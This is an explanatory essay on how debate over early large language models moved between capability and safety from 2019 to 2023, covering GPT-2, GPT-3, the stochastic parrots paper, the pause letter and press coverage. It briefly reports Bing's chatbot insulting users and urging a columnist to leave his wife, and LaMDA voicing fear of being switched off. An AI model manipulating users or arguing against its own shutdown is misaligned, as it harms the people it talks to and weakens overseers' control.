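# From what AI can do to how carefully it is built: the debate over early large language models

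## The two questions and a short timeline, 2019 to 2023

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a piece of text continues. Developers train it on huge amounts of text and then usually train it again to follow instructions. In 2019 these programs interested mainly researchers. ChatGPT, a chatbot built on one by the American company OpenAI, drew an estimated 100 million visitors in January 2023, two months after its launch. In the years between, people argued about what the programs could do, including whether they could write a decent essay, pass an exam, or understand anything at all. They also argued about how companies built, tested and released them, and who might be harmed. Whether attention shifted from ability to safety depends a good deal on what counts as a shift.

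### One chatbot, two questions

A capability question is about what a model can do, such as whether ChatGPT can find the fault in a piece of computer code. A safety question is about how people build, test, release and oversee a model so that it does no harm. Examples are whether ChatGPT will refuse to help someone hurt another person, and whether OpenAI checked this before opening it to the public. OpenAI (2022) addressed both kinds of question in the post that introduced the chatbot. It included a conversation in which ChatGPT helps a programmer whose code is failing, and it conceded that the system would sometimes comply with harmful requests or give biased answers. Safety in this broad sense includes bias, deliberate misuse and the more distant worry that people might lose control of a very capable system.

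Some cases are hard to assign to one question or the other. OpenAI gave ChatGPT and an earlier model, InstructGPT, the same trick prompt: "Tell me about when Christopher Columbus came to the US in 2015." InstructGPT described the visit as if it had happened. ChatGPT's answer began with the fact that Columbus died in 1506. That looks like a gain in ability, but OpenAI listed the reduction in untruthful answers among its safety measures. Two careful people sorting articles or papers into "capability" and "safety" may therefore classify such a case differently.

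### How developers make a large language model

The first stage is next-word prediction. Given a stretch of text, the program assigns a probability to each possible next word. A training procedure compares this prediction with the word that follows, then slightly adjusts the program's internal numbers, known as parameters or weights, to make the right word more likely next time. OpenAI trained GPT-2, announced in February 2019, on 8 million web pages, chosen because users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to them and other users had approved. It did not train GPT-2 specifically to translate or summarise. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that such varied text already contains many demonstrations of these tasks, so a program that gets better at predicting the text also learns to do some of them.

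Next came scale. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and 40 gigabytes of training text. GPT-3, in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and 570 gigabytes. The method hardly changed: Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, described a fairly straightforward enlargement of the GPT-2 approach. What made the expense attractive was a regularity that researchers call a scaling law. Write L for the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, and C for the amount of computation spent on training. Then, to a good approximation,

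L(C) = aC^b + c

where a and b are numbers fitted to smaller models (b is negative, so loss falls as computation grows) and c is a floor that no amount of computation removes. A company could train a few small models, draw the curve, and estimate how well a far larger one would predict text before paying for it.

A model fresh from this training continues text rather than following instructions. Given a question, it may well add five more, because lists of questions are common on the web. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) sets out the three-step remedy that OpenAI later used for ChatGPT.

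1. Forty contractors helped to build a set of about 13,000 prompts with good answers written by hand, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. Contractors ranked alternative answers to some 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a second program, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer.
3. The language model answered prompts from a set of about 31,000, the reward model scored the answers, and the training procedure pushed the language model towards higher scores.

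Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times its size. Safety improved less consistently. The new models produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs when the prompt asked for respectful language, but showed no significant improvement on two tests of bias. Ouyang and colleagues also acknowledged that the method mostly served the wishes of the contractors and the researchers who instructed them, rather than "human values" in general.

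Roughly speaking, the models of 2023 got their ability from the first round of training and their good behaviour from the second. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that GPT-4 did as well on multiple-choice exam questions, on average, before the human-feedback stage as after it. The division has since become less clear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than a hundred experts, attributes a growing share of recent capability gains to later training and to extra computation when a model is used.

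### Why developers asked about ability first

GPT-3 was trained to predict the next word, so the only way to learn whether it could add was to train it and then give it addition problems. An engineer who writes a calculator, by contrast, knows it will add because the code is written to do that. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on more than two dozen existing test sets and several new tasks, such as unscrambling words.

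The results could surprise the people who built the models. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, several of whom had worked on GPT-3, argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that particular skills can jump even as loss falls smoothly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent at 13 billion and 80 per cent at 175 billion. They compared this with weather, where a seasonal average is easier to forecast than any given day. One skill is a tiny part of what a model does, so it can change quickly while overall performance changes slowly.

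A safety hazard may therefore depend on an ability nobody has looked for. To illustrate this, Ganguli and colleagues gave language models of increasing size the records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and asked them to predict who would reoffend, a task the researchers thought no language model should be used for. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63 per cent of the time, close to the 66 per cent of COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring program. When the prompt mentioned race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, a worse ratio than the 1.92 of COMPAS, though it wrongly flagged a smaller proportion of both groups. No one had trained the models for this task, so a tester would have had no reason to check for racial bias in it before knowing that the models could do it.

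The order of work on GPT-4 fits the same pattern. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the document on risks that accompanied the model, training finished in August 2022, and in the same month the company began recruiting outside experts to probe for dangerous behaviour. More than 50 took part. Most of their testing had to wait for versions with some instruction training, because the raw model was too hard for them to use effectively.

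Part of the argument is open to challenge, because some of the jumps may come from how researchers score the models. Suppose, to simplify, that a sum has a three-digit answer, the model gets each digit right or wrong independently, and only a perfect answer counts. Scores of 1, 8 and 80 per cent then correspond to about 22, 43 and 93 per cent of digits right, which is a much more gradual rise. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) attributes the earlier findings of unpredictability to the choice of measure. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4 lends this view some support. Before the model had finished training, the company forecast its success on sets of programming problems from the results of models that had used at most a thousandth of the computation, and most of the forecasts were close. But OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, which small models solve too rarely to give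 a usable figure, and added that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict".

Most later work falls between the two positions. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) cites a finding that one can predict a model's combined score over many tasks but not its score on a single one. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still considers predicting specific abilities an unsolved problem, even with carefully built measures. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that accuracy can follow simple curves under controlled conditions, but that later training leaves models with similar computing budgets far apart in accuracy.

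A better measure also helps only with a skill that somebody has thought to measure. *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) separates the problem of forecasting what a model of a given size will be able to do from the problem of listing everything such models could ever do, which may be an endless list. The reoffending experiment belongs to the second, harder problem.

None of this excuses neglecting harms that people already knew about. Ganguli and colleagues found that toxic output rose smoothly with model size, so developers could predict it. People also raised safety questions before ChatGPT. OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 in 2019 because, having seen how well the model wrote, it feared fake news, impersonation and spam. In October 2020, researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and elsewhere met to discuss GPT-3. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal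 Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) organised its summary of the meeting around what the models could do and how their widespread use would affect society. Work on ability came first, but researchers were also considering harms and social effects.

### The main events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 February 2019 | OpenAI announces GPT-2 and withholds the full model |
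| May 2020 | OpenAI researchers publish the GPT-3 paper |
| March 2021 | Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors publish the "stochastic parrots" paper, a critique of ever-larger language models |
| 2022 | Blake Lemoine, then at Google, claims that the company's language model LaMDA is sentient |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT, free to use |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
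| 22 March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, dates its open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems |
| 30 May 2023 | Hundreds of AI experts and public figures sign a statement on the risk of extinction from AI |
| November 2023 | Governments meet at Bletchley Park in England for a summit on AI safety |

The pause letter is dated 22 March, but *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, published by Mila, the Montreal AI institute that Bengio founded, gives 29 March as the date he and others signed it. The one-week difference matters mainly to someone counting newspaper articles day by day.

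ChatGPT, GPT-4, the open letter and the extinction statement all appeared within six months. A comparison of the periods before and after ChatGPT that runs into the summer of 2023 therefore cannot easily separate the effect of a popular product from the effect of two organised campaigns.

### What would count as a shift

A shift toward safety could mean that people say more about it, or that it makes up a larger share of what they say about language models. Volume alone is weak evidence, because after ChatGPT people said more about nearly everything to do with language models. Share is a stricter test, and safety's share can fall even as its volume grows. If a newspaper printed 100 articles on language models one year, 10 of them about safety, and 1,000 the next year, 80 of them about safety, its safety coverage would have grown eightfold while the share fell from 10 per cent to 8.

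A third sense is tone. Writers can give the same space to a chatbot's false statements but treat them as a joke one year and a menace the next. A fourth is whose views are reported. Reporters might discuss harm as often as before but interview company executives instead of researchers on bias, or the reverse, and readers would get a different idea of what the harm is. The last sense is conduct. Developers may test longer before release, publish more or less about their models, or delay a product, and governments may pass laws. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a change of this kind, in what laboratories train and research. The letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May 2023, which added to the volume of discussion about safety whether or not any laboratory stopped a training run.

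A company can publish more about the risks of its models while disclosing less about how it built them. In the GPT-3 paper, the results run from page 10 to page 29, while misuse, bias and energy use together take up pages 34 to 39. For GPT-4, OpenAI produced a separate system card covering twelve areas of risk, from false statements to weapons. This gave safety much more space, and the months of outside testing were a change in conduct too. But the GPT-3 paper had given the size and layout of every version of the model. For GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, its hardware, the computation used and how the company had assembled its training data, citing both competition and safety. This left outsiders with less information to check what OpenAI said about the risks. People disagreed about whether the secrecy was itself a precaution.

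No single kind of evidence covers all five senses. The participants' own papers and letters show what they believed and asked for, but not how many people listened. Researchers can use news archives to measure volume, share and tone and to identify who was quoted, but the archives reveal little about what happened inside laboratories. Users' posts record enthusiasm and complaints only among people who post. Polls can reach other people, but they cover only the questions the pollster chose. An experiment can show whether reading about extinction makes people care less about bias. This is relevant to how share might change, but it doesn't show that share did change in the press. The history of terms helps show which concerns had a name at a given date, and were therefore easy to raise. Counts of research papers measure share among specialists. Studying conduct requires looking at what developers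 disclosed and what companies and governments promised, along with further evidence of whether the promises were kept.

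## What developers, critics and signatories wrote, 2019 to 2023

OpenAI's February 2019 blog post announcing GPT-2 covered both ability and safety. Excluding the sample passages, about three-fifths of the text describes what the model could do, and the rest is about misuse and OpenAI's decision to withhold the full version. Over the next four years, some other authors wrote mainly about performance and some only about danger, although the most alarmed usually relied on a claim about what the models could do or would soon be able to do.

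### GPT-2 and the charge of publicity

OpenAI reported that GPT-2 set records on several standard tests. One was the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a model can identify what a pronoun refers to when grammar alone can't settle it. GPT-2 scored 70.7 per cent, above the previous record of 63.7 but below the human score of above 92. OpenAI also acknowledged that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and that even on familiar subjects such as Brexit it produced a reasonable passage only about half the time.

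OpenAI kept back the training data, the training code and the full model, and released a version about 8 per cent of the size. It called this an experiment, admitted that it might be the wrong decision, and acknowledged that other groups could reproduce the work. It hoped the delay would give researchers time to discuss the consequences, and wanted governments to monitor how such systems spread. Axios reported in *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* that no major research group was previously known to have cited safety as a reason for keeping AI work secret.

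OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 annoyed many researchers. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, written the day after the announcement, Howard (2019) found that academics who work on language had reacted mostly negatively. They complained that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract press coverage. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, was among those who dismissed the decision as fear-mongering and a publicity stunt.

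In an essay that Zeus News reproduced, the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton criticized OpenAI for keeping GPT-2 private. He thought the model was good work but entirely ordinary, an advance that any of dozens of laboratories might make within a month or two. If so, keeping it private protected nobody. He also noticed that the big news stories appeared at the same time as OpenAI's post, which suggested that the company had arranged the coverage. Yet he allowed that OpenAI's staff might be sincerely worried, and he shared the worry, having trained networks in 2015 to write fake product reviews in the style of particular reviewers.

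Howard considered what withholding GPT-2 would achieve. OpenAI had trained its earlier model on eight graphics processors for a month. GPT-2 was about ten times larger, so he assumed it would need 80 processors for a month. He estimated that renting them would cost about $50,000, or perhaps $100,000 with trial and error. A government running a disinformation campaign could easily pay that, but a small group trying to detect the fakes might not be able to. Withholding the model would therefore hamper defenders more than the best-funded attackers, though it would also give everyone a couple of months to prepare. He compared sudden release to a "zero-day" attack in computer security, where attackers exploit a flaw before anyone has had a chance to fix it. He said he didn't know what OpenAI should do.

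The EFF, an American digital-rights group, complained that OpenAI had listed general risks without rigorously assessing them, and that outsiders couldn't study those risks without the model. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that the company was right to withhold it, because fake media had never been so easy to make and people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

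OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November. By August it had found no attempt at malicious use, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). But readers in a Cornell University study believed GPT-2's articles nearly as often as New York Times articles. Vanya Cohen, a recent graduate of Brown University, had already rebuilt the model and thought withholding it mainly slowed work on detecting fakes. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, saw little use in the delay because the model was easy to copy, but she thought it might set a helpful precedent.

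OpenAI's staff had been watching online forums where people discuss disinformation and fraud. In the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues reported that people there talked a good deal about misuse after the GPT-2 announcement, and that this talk rose and fell with press coverage. They knew of no successful use since, so the fears of 2019 had not come true by the middle of 2020. The publicity may have given some fraudsters the idea.

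It is hard to tell from documents whether OpenAI wanted the publicity. It had nothing to sell in February 2019, and its first commercial product came out in June 2020, according to Slashdot's *Trillions of Words Analyzed, OpenAI Sets Loose AI Language Colossus*, which relayed a Bloomberg report. But it did have reason to court investors, since it set up a profit-making arm in March 2019 and received $1 billion from Microsoft in July. OpenAI had also predicted in its charter, nearly a year before GPT-2, that safety concerns would reduce what it published, which makes a stunt invented for the occasion less likely. The company could have been sincerely worried and still have planned a press campaign, which is roughly what Lipton thought.

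### The GPT-3 paper

Most of the GPT-3 paper of May 2020 is about performance. Its main claim is that a large enough model can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, with no further training, which researchers call few-shot learning. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 got 64.3 per cent right with no examples and 71.2 per cent with several. The second score matched or beat those of specially trained systems that also had to answer from memory.

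The pages on harm are fewer, but they contain real measurements. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 openings such as "The detective was a" for 388 occupations and compared the probabilities of male and female words coming next. Male words were likelier for 83 per cent of the occupations. To summarise the size of the gap, they averaged this quantity over all the occupations:

log( P(female word) / P(male word) )

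The average log ratio of female to male word probabilities was −1.11. If the logarithm is natural, a female word was typically about a third as likely as a male word. Adding "competent" to the prompt, as in "The competent detective was a", lowered the average to −2.14, or about an eighth, while adding "incompetent" left it almost unchanged at −1.15. The researchers also found that words such as "terrorism" appeared more often near Islam than near other religions.

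People had difficulty telling GPT-3's news articles from human ones, a result that bears on both questions. The abstract of "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" lists it among the findings about what the model can do, and the researchers call it "a concerning milestone" in their discussion of misuse.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" called for more research on few-shot learning and on bias, including work that takes account of the communities affected. It did not propose withholding the model, and OpenAI began selling access to its language models about two weeks after the paper appeared.

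*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a Stanford University survey of the field, found it impressive that a single model, GPT-3, could come close to the best results with so little task-specific data. It also noted that GPT-3 could produce unpredictable and false text, and that only wealthy organisations could build such a model. Tamkin and colleagues, recording the workshop in October 2020, wrote that GPT-3's bias was hard to analyse because researchers usually analyse bias in relation to a particular use, and GPT-3 had none. One participant pointed out that every dataset is biased somehow, so the practical task is to deal with harmful biases according to some legal or moral standard, though the participants left open who should set it.

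### "Stochastic parrots" and the dispute at Google

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) emphasized the harms of large language models. Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru had been co-leader of Google's Ethical AI team. They asked whether language models could be too big and gave several reasons to think so. Training takes a lot of energy, and the people climate change hurts most rarely benefit from an English-language model. Text from the web over-represents some groups and carries their prejudices, and nobody can properly document a collection that large.

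"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" is best known for arguing that a language model learns which words go together without reference to what they mean, so the reader has to supply the meaning. On this view, a false or bigoted passage can seem to have a mind behind it simply because it is fluent. The "parrot" in the title is a program that repeats language in this way, and "stochastic" means that chance plays a part. This is a claim about ability in a paper that is otherwise mostly about harm.

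Most of the paper's recommendations were about how developers should behave. Bender and colleagues wanted them to weigh environmental and financial costs first, to select and document training data instead of taking everything on the web, and to check before building a model whether it suited the people it would affect. They also encouraged research that did not depend on ever larger models. Bender told her university's news service, UW News, that the paper was the first exhaustive review of the literature on these risks.

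"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" was famous before it was published, because Google had asked Timnit Gebru to withdraw it. On 2 December 2020 she tweeted that the company had fired her. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, told staff that she had said she would resign unless Google met certain conditions, which it would not do. MIT Technology Review (2020) also reported Gebru's account, in which she had asked to negotiate. Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's Ethical AI team with Gebru and is listed on the paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", lost her job too (Language Log, *Stochastic parrots*).

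Dean also gave a scholarly reason, saying that the paper "ignored too much relevant research" (quoted in Fortune, 2020), such as newer work on making models more efficient and less biased. A leading academic conference nevertheless accepted the paper, which suggests it met the field's usual standard, though it may still have left out work that its critics think important. Google also had a commercial interest in the subject, because a large language model already powered parts of its search results.

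Tech Brew's *Inside a Hot-Button Research Paper* (2021) reports that search traffic for "large language models" went from zero to 100 in the week after Gebru's tweet. The figure looks like Google Trends' index, in which 100 marks a term's busiest period, so it shows a sudden rise but not how many people searched. Still, a fair number of people seem to have first looked up the term because of a quarrel about safety, two years before ChatGPT.

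### LaMDA and Bing

Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, had been checking whether LaMDA, the company's conversational language model, produced discriminatory or hateful speech. In June 2022 he told the Washington Post that he believed the model was sentient. He also published an edited transcript in which LaMDA produced statements about having feelings and a fear of being switched off. He wanted Google to seek the model's consent before experimenting on it. Google replied that its reviewers had found that the evidence was against his claim. It put him on leave for breaking confidentiality and dismissed him in July.

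The transcript is weak evidence of sentience. Lemoine told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. A program trained to give plausible replies is quite likely to agree. Gebru and Mitchell wrote in the same newspaper that they had warned Google about the mistake of believing such a program is sentient. Lemoine's claim is also hard to classify as a claim about capability or safety, because it concerned what the model was and possible harm to the model itself.

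In February 2023 Microsoft opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited group of users. Within days some users posted conversations in which it insulted them or insisted that the year was still 2022. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, published a two-hour conversation in which the chatbot said its name was Sydney, told him it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. He had partly encouraged this by asking about its "shadow self", a Jungian term for the hidden side of a personality. Microsoft said that very long sessions could confuse the model, and it limited conversations to five exchanges.

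On 14 March Microsoft confirmed that the new Bing ran on GPT-4. Members of the public had therefore been using a version of GPT-4 for about five weeks before OpenAI published its account of the model's risks, and had run into behaviour that months of expert testing had not kept out of the product. The episode brought unpredictability, previously a subject for research papers, to the attention of newspaper readers.

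### The pause letter and the extinction statement

The Future of Life Institute published its open letter about a week after GPT-4's release. Signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. They wanted laboratories and independent experts to use the time to write shared safety rules. They did not ask OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4, or anyone to stop AI research in general, although much of the argument about the letter suggested a broader demand. A longer list of requests got less attention: outside audits, tracking of very capable systems and large stocks of computing power, public money for technical safety research, watermarks on AI-generated material, and legal liability for harm.

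The letter is almost entirely about safety, but its case for acting at once rests on what AI systems can already do. It described current systems as "becoming human-competitive at general tasks" and cited a study by Microsoft researchers that had found "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4. The dangers it listed included propaganda, lost jobs and the loss of control of civilisation.

The letter also cited the parrots paper as evidence of risk, and the researchers who wrote that paper responded within days. They agreed with some of the requests, including watermarking, but objected to the talk of powerful digital minds, which they considered hype that drew attention away from the companies responsible. They pointed to firms that took people's data without permission, exploited the workers who prepared it, and concentrated power in a few hands. They asked for laws that would make companies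 disclose their training data and answer for what their systems produce. Both groups wanted regulation, but the critics wanted to control what companies were already doing rather than how powerful the next model could be, as the letter proposed.

Others objected to the letter for different reasons. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued for years that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, thought a six-month pause was far too short and wanted an indefinite halt. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Bill Gates doubted that a pause by one group would solve anything. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but the laboratories did not pause.

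On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It did not mention AI's abilities, its present harms or what anyone should do. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence so that more people could agree to it. This attracted a wide range of signatories, including more than 100 professors of AI and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who could sign without promising to slow anything down.

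Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, shared the statement and said his government was looking at it very carefully. Critics, including some at Human Rights Watch, thought speculation about the future would distract from known harms, a claim researchers later tested by experiment. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, replied that societies can manage several risks at once, and named bias, misinformation and cyberattacks among the urgent ones.

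### Four positions, and who holds them now

By the end of 2023 there were roughly four positions in the argument.

| Position | Main claim | What its holders wanted | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts for speed | AI will make life far better, so delay costs lives | Few limits on development | Marc Andreessen, a technology investor |
| Critics of present harms | Companies are already hurting people | Disclosure, accountability, protection for workers | Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender |
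| Those who fear loss of control | Much more capable systems could escape human control | A pause or strict limits, and research on control | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Yoshua Bengio |
| Sceptics about capability | The models can do less than admirers and alarmists think | Less fanfare and better evidence | Gary Marcus, a psychologist |

These rows don't divide people neatly. Marcus signed the pause letter, since someone can oppose rushing out a system precisely because they think it is unreliable. Bender is concerned about present harms and also strongly doubts what the models can do. Dario Amodei signed the extinction statement while running Anthropic, which builds some of the most capable models. ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*, a 2023 guide to the factions, found the groups fluid and noted that insiders sometimes disagreed about basic definitions. "AI safety" had once meant practical matters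 such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing.

Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* included business and national security in the debate, alongside distant dangers and immediate problems. This is a fair correction to accounts of the debate based on manifestos, because someone who mainly wants to sell a model or stay ahead of China may have no strong view about extinction or bias and still have more influence than people who do.

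Andreessen made the best-known case for speed in two essays published in 2023. He argued that slowing AI down would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and that preventing such progress was a form of murder. He listed both "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the ideas he considered hostile, rejecting both the people who feared extinction and the critics of present harms. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) associated him with "effective accelerationism", a movement to develop and spread AI as fast as possible, and described him as being as certain of utopia as the people he called doomers were of disaster.

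The AI industry itself is now divided over whether to favor speed or control. Amodei argues that AI could wipe out humanity unless laboratories and governments guide it carefully. Prominent investors in OpenAI think such fears are misplaced and that delay would condemn millions of people to needless suffering. Even so, in November 2026 leaders of both Anthropic and OpenAI proposed pacing or limiting development.

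Political allegiance does not reliably predict where people stand in the debate. In *A guide to the AI tribes*, Justen notes that Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren ended up on the same side of an AI bill. He also describes the company founded to build AI safely as a target for accusations of hypocrisy. Justen discloses that Coefficient Giving, which funds his employer, is a major participant in the debate.

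### Is alarm a kind of advertising?

Lee Vinsel, who studies the history of technology at Virginia Tech, extended the publicity charge to technology in general in a February 2021 essay. He used the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a seller's claims about a technology and turns them into a warning. The company says its product will transform society, and the critic agrees but expects the result to be dreadful. If the product doesn't work very well, both are wrong, and fewer people look at its ordinary faults. He argued that academics also gain from criti-hype, because dramatic problems attract attention and research money.

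A Guardian headline about GPT-2 read "brace for the robot apocalypse" at a time when the program produced a decent passage about half the time. By 2023, suspicion of such warnings had become more specific. If the head of a company says its technology might end humanity, investors may conclude that it is extremely powerful, and new rules may weigh more heavily on smaller rivals. ITPro Today reported that some people suspected Elon Musk of backing the pause to give himself time to catch up. He announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

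Many of those who gave warnings had no product to sell. Bengio was a university professor. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make these systems possible, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks. The specialists in pandemics, climate and nuclear disarmament who signed the extinction statement weren't selling chatbots either. Gebru and Mitchell lost their jobs after voicing their criticism.

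That is a good answer to the charge of salesmanship, but it only partly answers Vinsel, since academics also care about reputation and research funding. Knowing someone's motives also doesn't establish whether their warning is true. It is more useful to ask whether anyone has demonstrated the ability the warning depends on. In 2019, often nobody had. Several of those abilities are now well established, so it is harder to dismiss a warning as hype merely because it assumes powerful models. But demonstrating these abilities doesn't show whether a powerful model would lead to extinction.

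### Early claims about limits

Some of the same texts contain claims about what language models couldn't do, a few of which can be checked against results from 2026.

Brown and colleagues noticed that GPT-3 had special difficulty with everyday physics, such as the question "If I put cheese into the fridge, will it melt?" It also did little better than chance at judging whether one sentence implies another. They reported these as faults in one model and suggested that its design might explain some of them. Current language models answer such questions routinely, so these faults were not signs of a permanent barrier.

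The same researchers made a broader forecast, which has proved more accurate. They wrote that simply enlarging a model that learns by prediction was "likely to hit limits" and that developers would probably have to add something else. They suggested learning goals from people, training by reward, and using images as well as text. Developers have since done all three, and training after the prediction stage has become an important source of new ability. The forecast was about right that developers would change how they train models, though wrong if read as a limit on what these systems could achieve.

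The parrot argument is harder to test, but its popular form, that a program which recombines text can never produce anything both new and correct, is false. In 2026, AI systems built on language models proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, and proof-checking software verified each step. The systems could not have copied the proofs, because nobody had written them before, and the software does not fill in missing meaning as a generous reader might.

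Bender and colleagues made a narrower claim. They tied meaning to a speaker's intention to communicate, and a correct proof doesn't show that a model has any such intention. They were also describing systems trained to predict text, whereas current ones receive a great deal of other training. Their philosophical point may therefore still hold, but it is of little help in predicting which tasks a model will fail.

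### What a signature can show

The number of signatures on the pause letter is poor evidence of how widely others shared its position. They came from people who had heard of the letter and chose to sign it, and there is no count of those who read it and decided against signing. The signatories also did not all agree with one another. Members of the IEEE, an engineers' association, gave various reasons for signing, including that nobody was reviewing or regulating the systems.

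A missing name is no easier to interpret than a signature. Yudkowsky declined to sign the pause letter because he thought it too weak. Gates and Altman did not sign it either, but both signed the extinction statement two months later. Someone who looked only at the pause letter's signatures would conclude that none of the three feared AI much.

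## What the news reported before and after ChatGPT

Several teams of researchers have searched news archives to see how reporting changed around ChatGPT's launch. One team found that popular news sites used language about danger more often after the launch, while others found that most coverage stayed neutral or positive. Much of the apparent conflict arises because the teams read different outlets and counted different things.

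### How content analysis works

Content analysis turns a large body of text into numbers. Researchers choose the outlets and dates, write rules for sorting the articles, and have people or software apply those rules to every article. For example, a coder might mark an article "cost" if it gives more weight to AI's problems than to its benefits. Because people can disagree about borderline cases, researchers usually have two or more coders sort some of the same material separately, then compare their answers.

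The plain percentage of matching answers flatters the coders, because two people who picked labels at random would sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa is a common correction:

κ = (P − E) / (1 − E)

P is the proportion of items on which the coders agreed. E is the proportion on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them used each label. Kappa is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance.

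In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024), two coders sorted 200 sentences from before the launch and 200 from after it into three groups. They agreed on 78.5 per cent of the earlier sentences and 81.5 per cent of the later ones, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, fell from 0.675 to 0.637. Both coders had put about two-thirds of the later sentences into the same group, which raised the agreement expected by chance from 34 per cent to 49 per cent. Many media researchers use a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, and treat results below 0.8 as tentative.

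### Three American newspapers before the launch

Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, studied AI coverage in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal from July 2021 to June 2022. They kept the 208 articles whose title or first paragraph dealt with AI. These articles cover AI of all kinds, from medical software to voice assistants, so they show how the newspapers covered AI in general before ChatGPT rather than opinion about language models in particular. Three graduate students coded each article on 40 points, and their agreement, measured by alpha, was generally above 0.8.

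Benefits outweighed costs in 46 per cent of the articles, and costs outweighed benefits in 37 per cent. Only a third were one-sided, with 18 per cent mentioning only benefits and 15 per cent only costs. The newspapers differed a good deal.

| Newspaper | Articles | Mostly costs | Mostly benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Post | 48 | 50% | 29% |
| New York Times | 60 | 43% | 38% |
| Wall Street Journal | 100 | 27% | 58% |
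| All three | 208 | 37% | 46% |

The Wall Street Journal, which writes largely for business readers, supplied almost half the articles. Without it, the result reverses, with 46 per cent of the remaining 108 articles stressing costs and 34 per cent stressing benefits. The finding that American newspapers were mildly favourable therefore depends on the Journal, which published more articles about AI than the other two newspapers and covered it more favourably.

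The most common criticism was that AI didn't work well enough, which appeared in 53 per cent of the articles. Concerns about power, regulation and oversight appeared in 27 per cent, bias and inequality in 25 per cent, and surveillance or privacy in 20 per cent, though an article could mention several of these. These newspapers were therefore covering bias and surveillance regularly well before ChatGPT. Only five articles mentioned mass job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence.

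Vicsek and colleagues call a period one of hype only if writers use extravagantly hopeful language and the amount of coverage is rising. The year did not meet the first condition, because grand promises were rare. Those that did appear usually took up a sentence or two and came from someone with a stake in the product. Whether the year met the second condition was less clear, because the three newspapers' coverage of AI had peaked in 2019 and then declined, but was still far above its level in the early 2010s.

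Disappointment was more common than hype, though most articles expressed neither. Sometimes it ran through a whole article. In July 2021 the New York Times looked back at Watson, the IBM system that had won a television quiz, as a lesson in overpromising. IBM had promoted it as a revolution in medicine and business. The Wall Street Journal, though optimistic, also ran articles attacking AI hype. Some journalists presented slow progress as good news because it meant that people would keep their jobs. Gebru and Mitchell published their warning about belief in sentient programs in the last weeks of this period. In it, they urged reporters not to fall for companies' exaggerated claims about what their systems could do.

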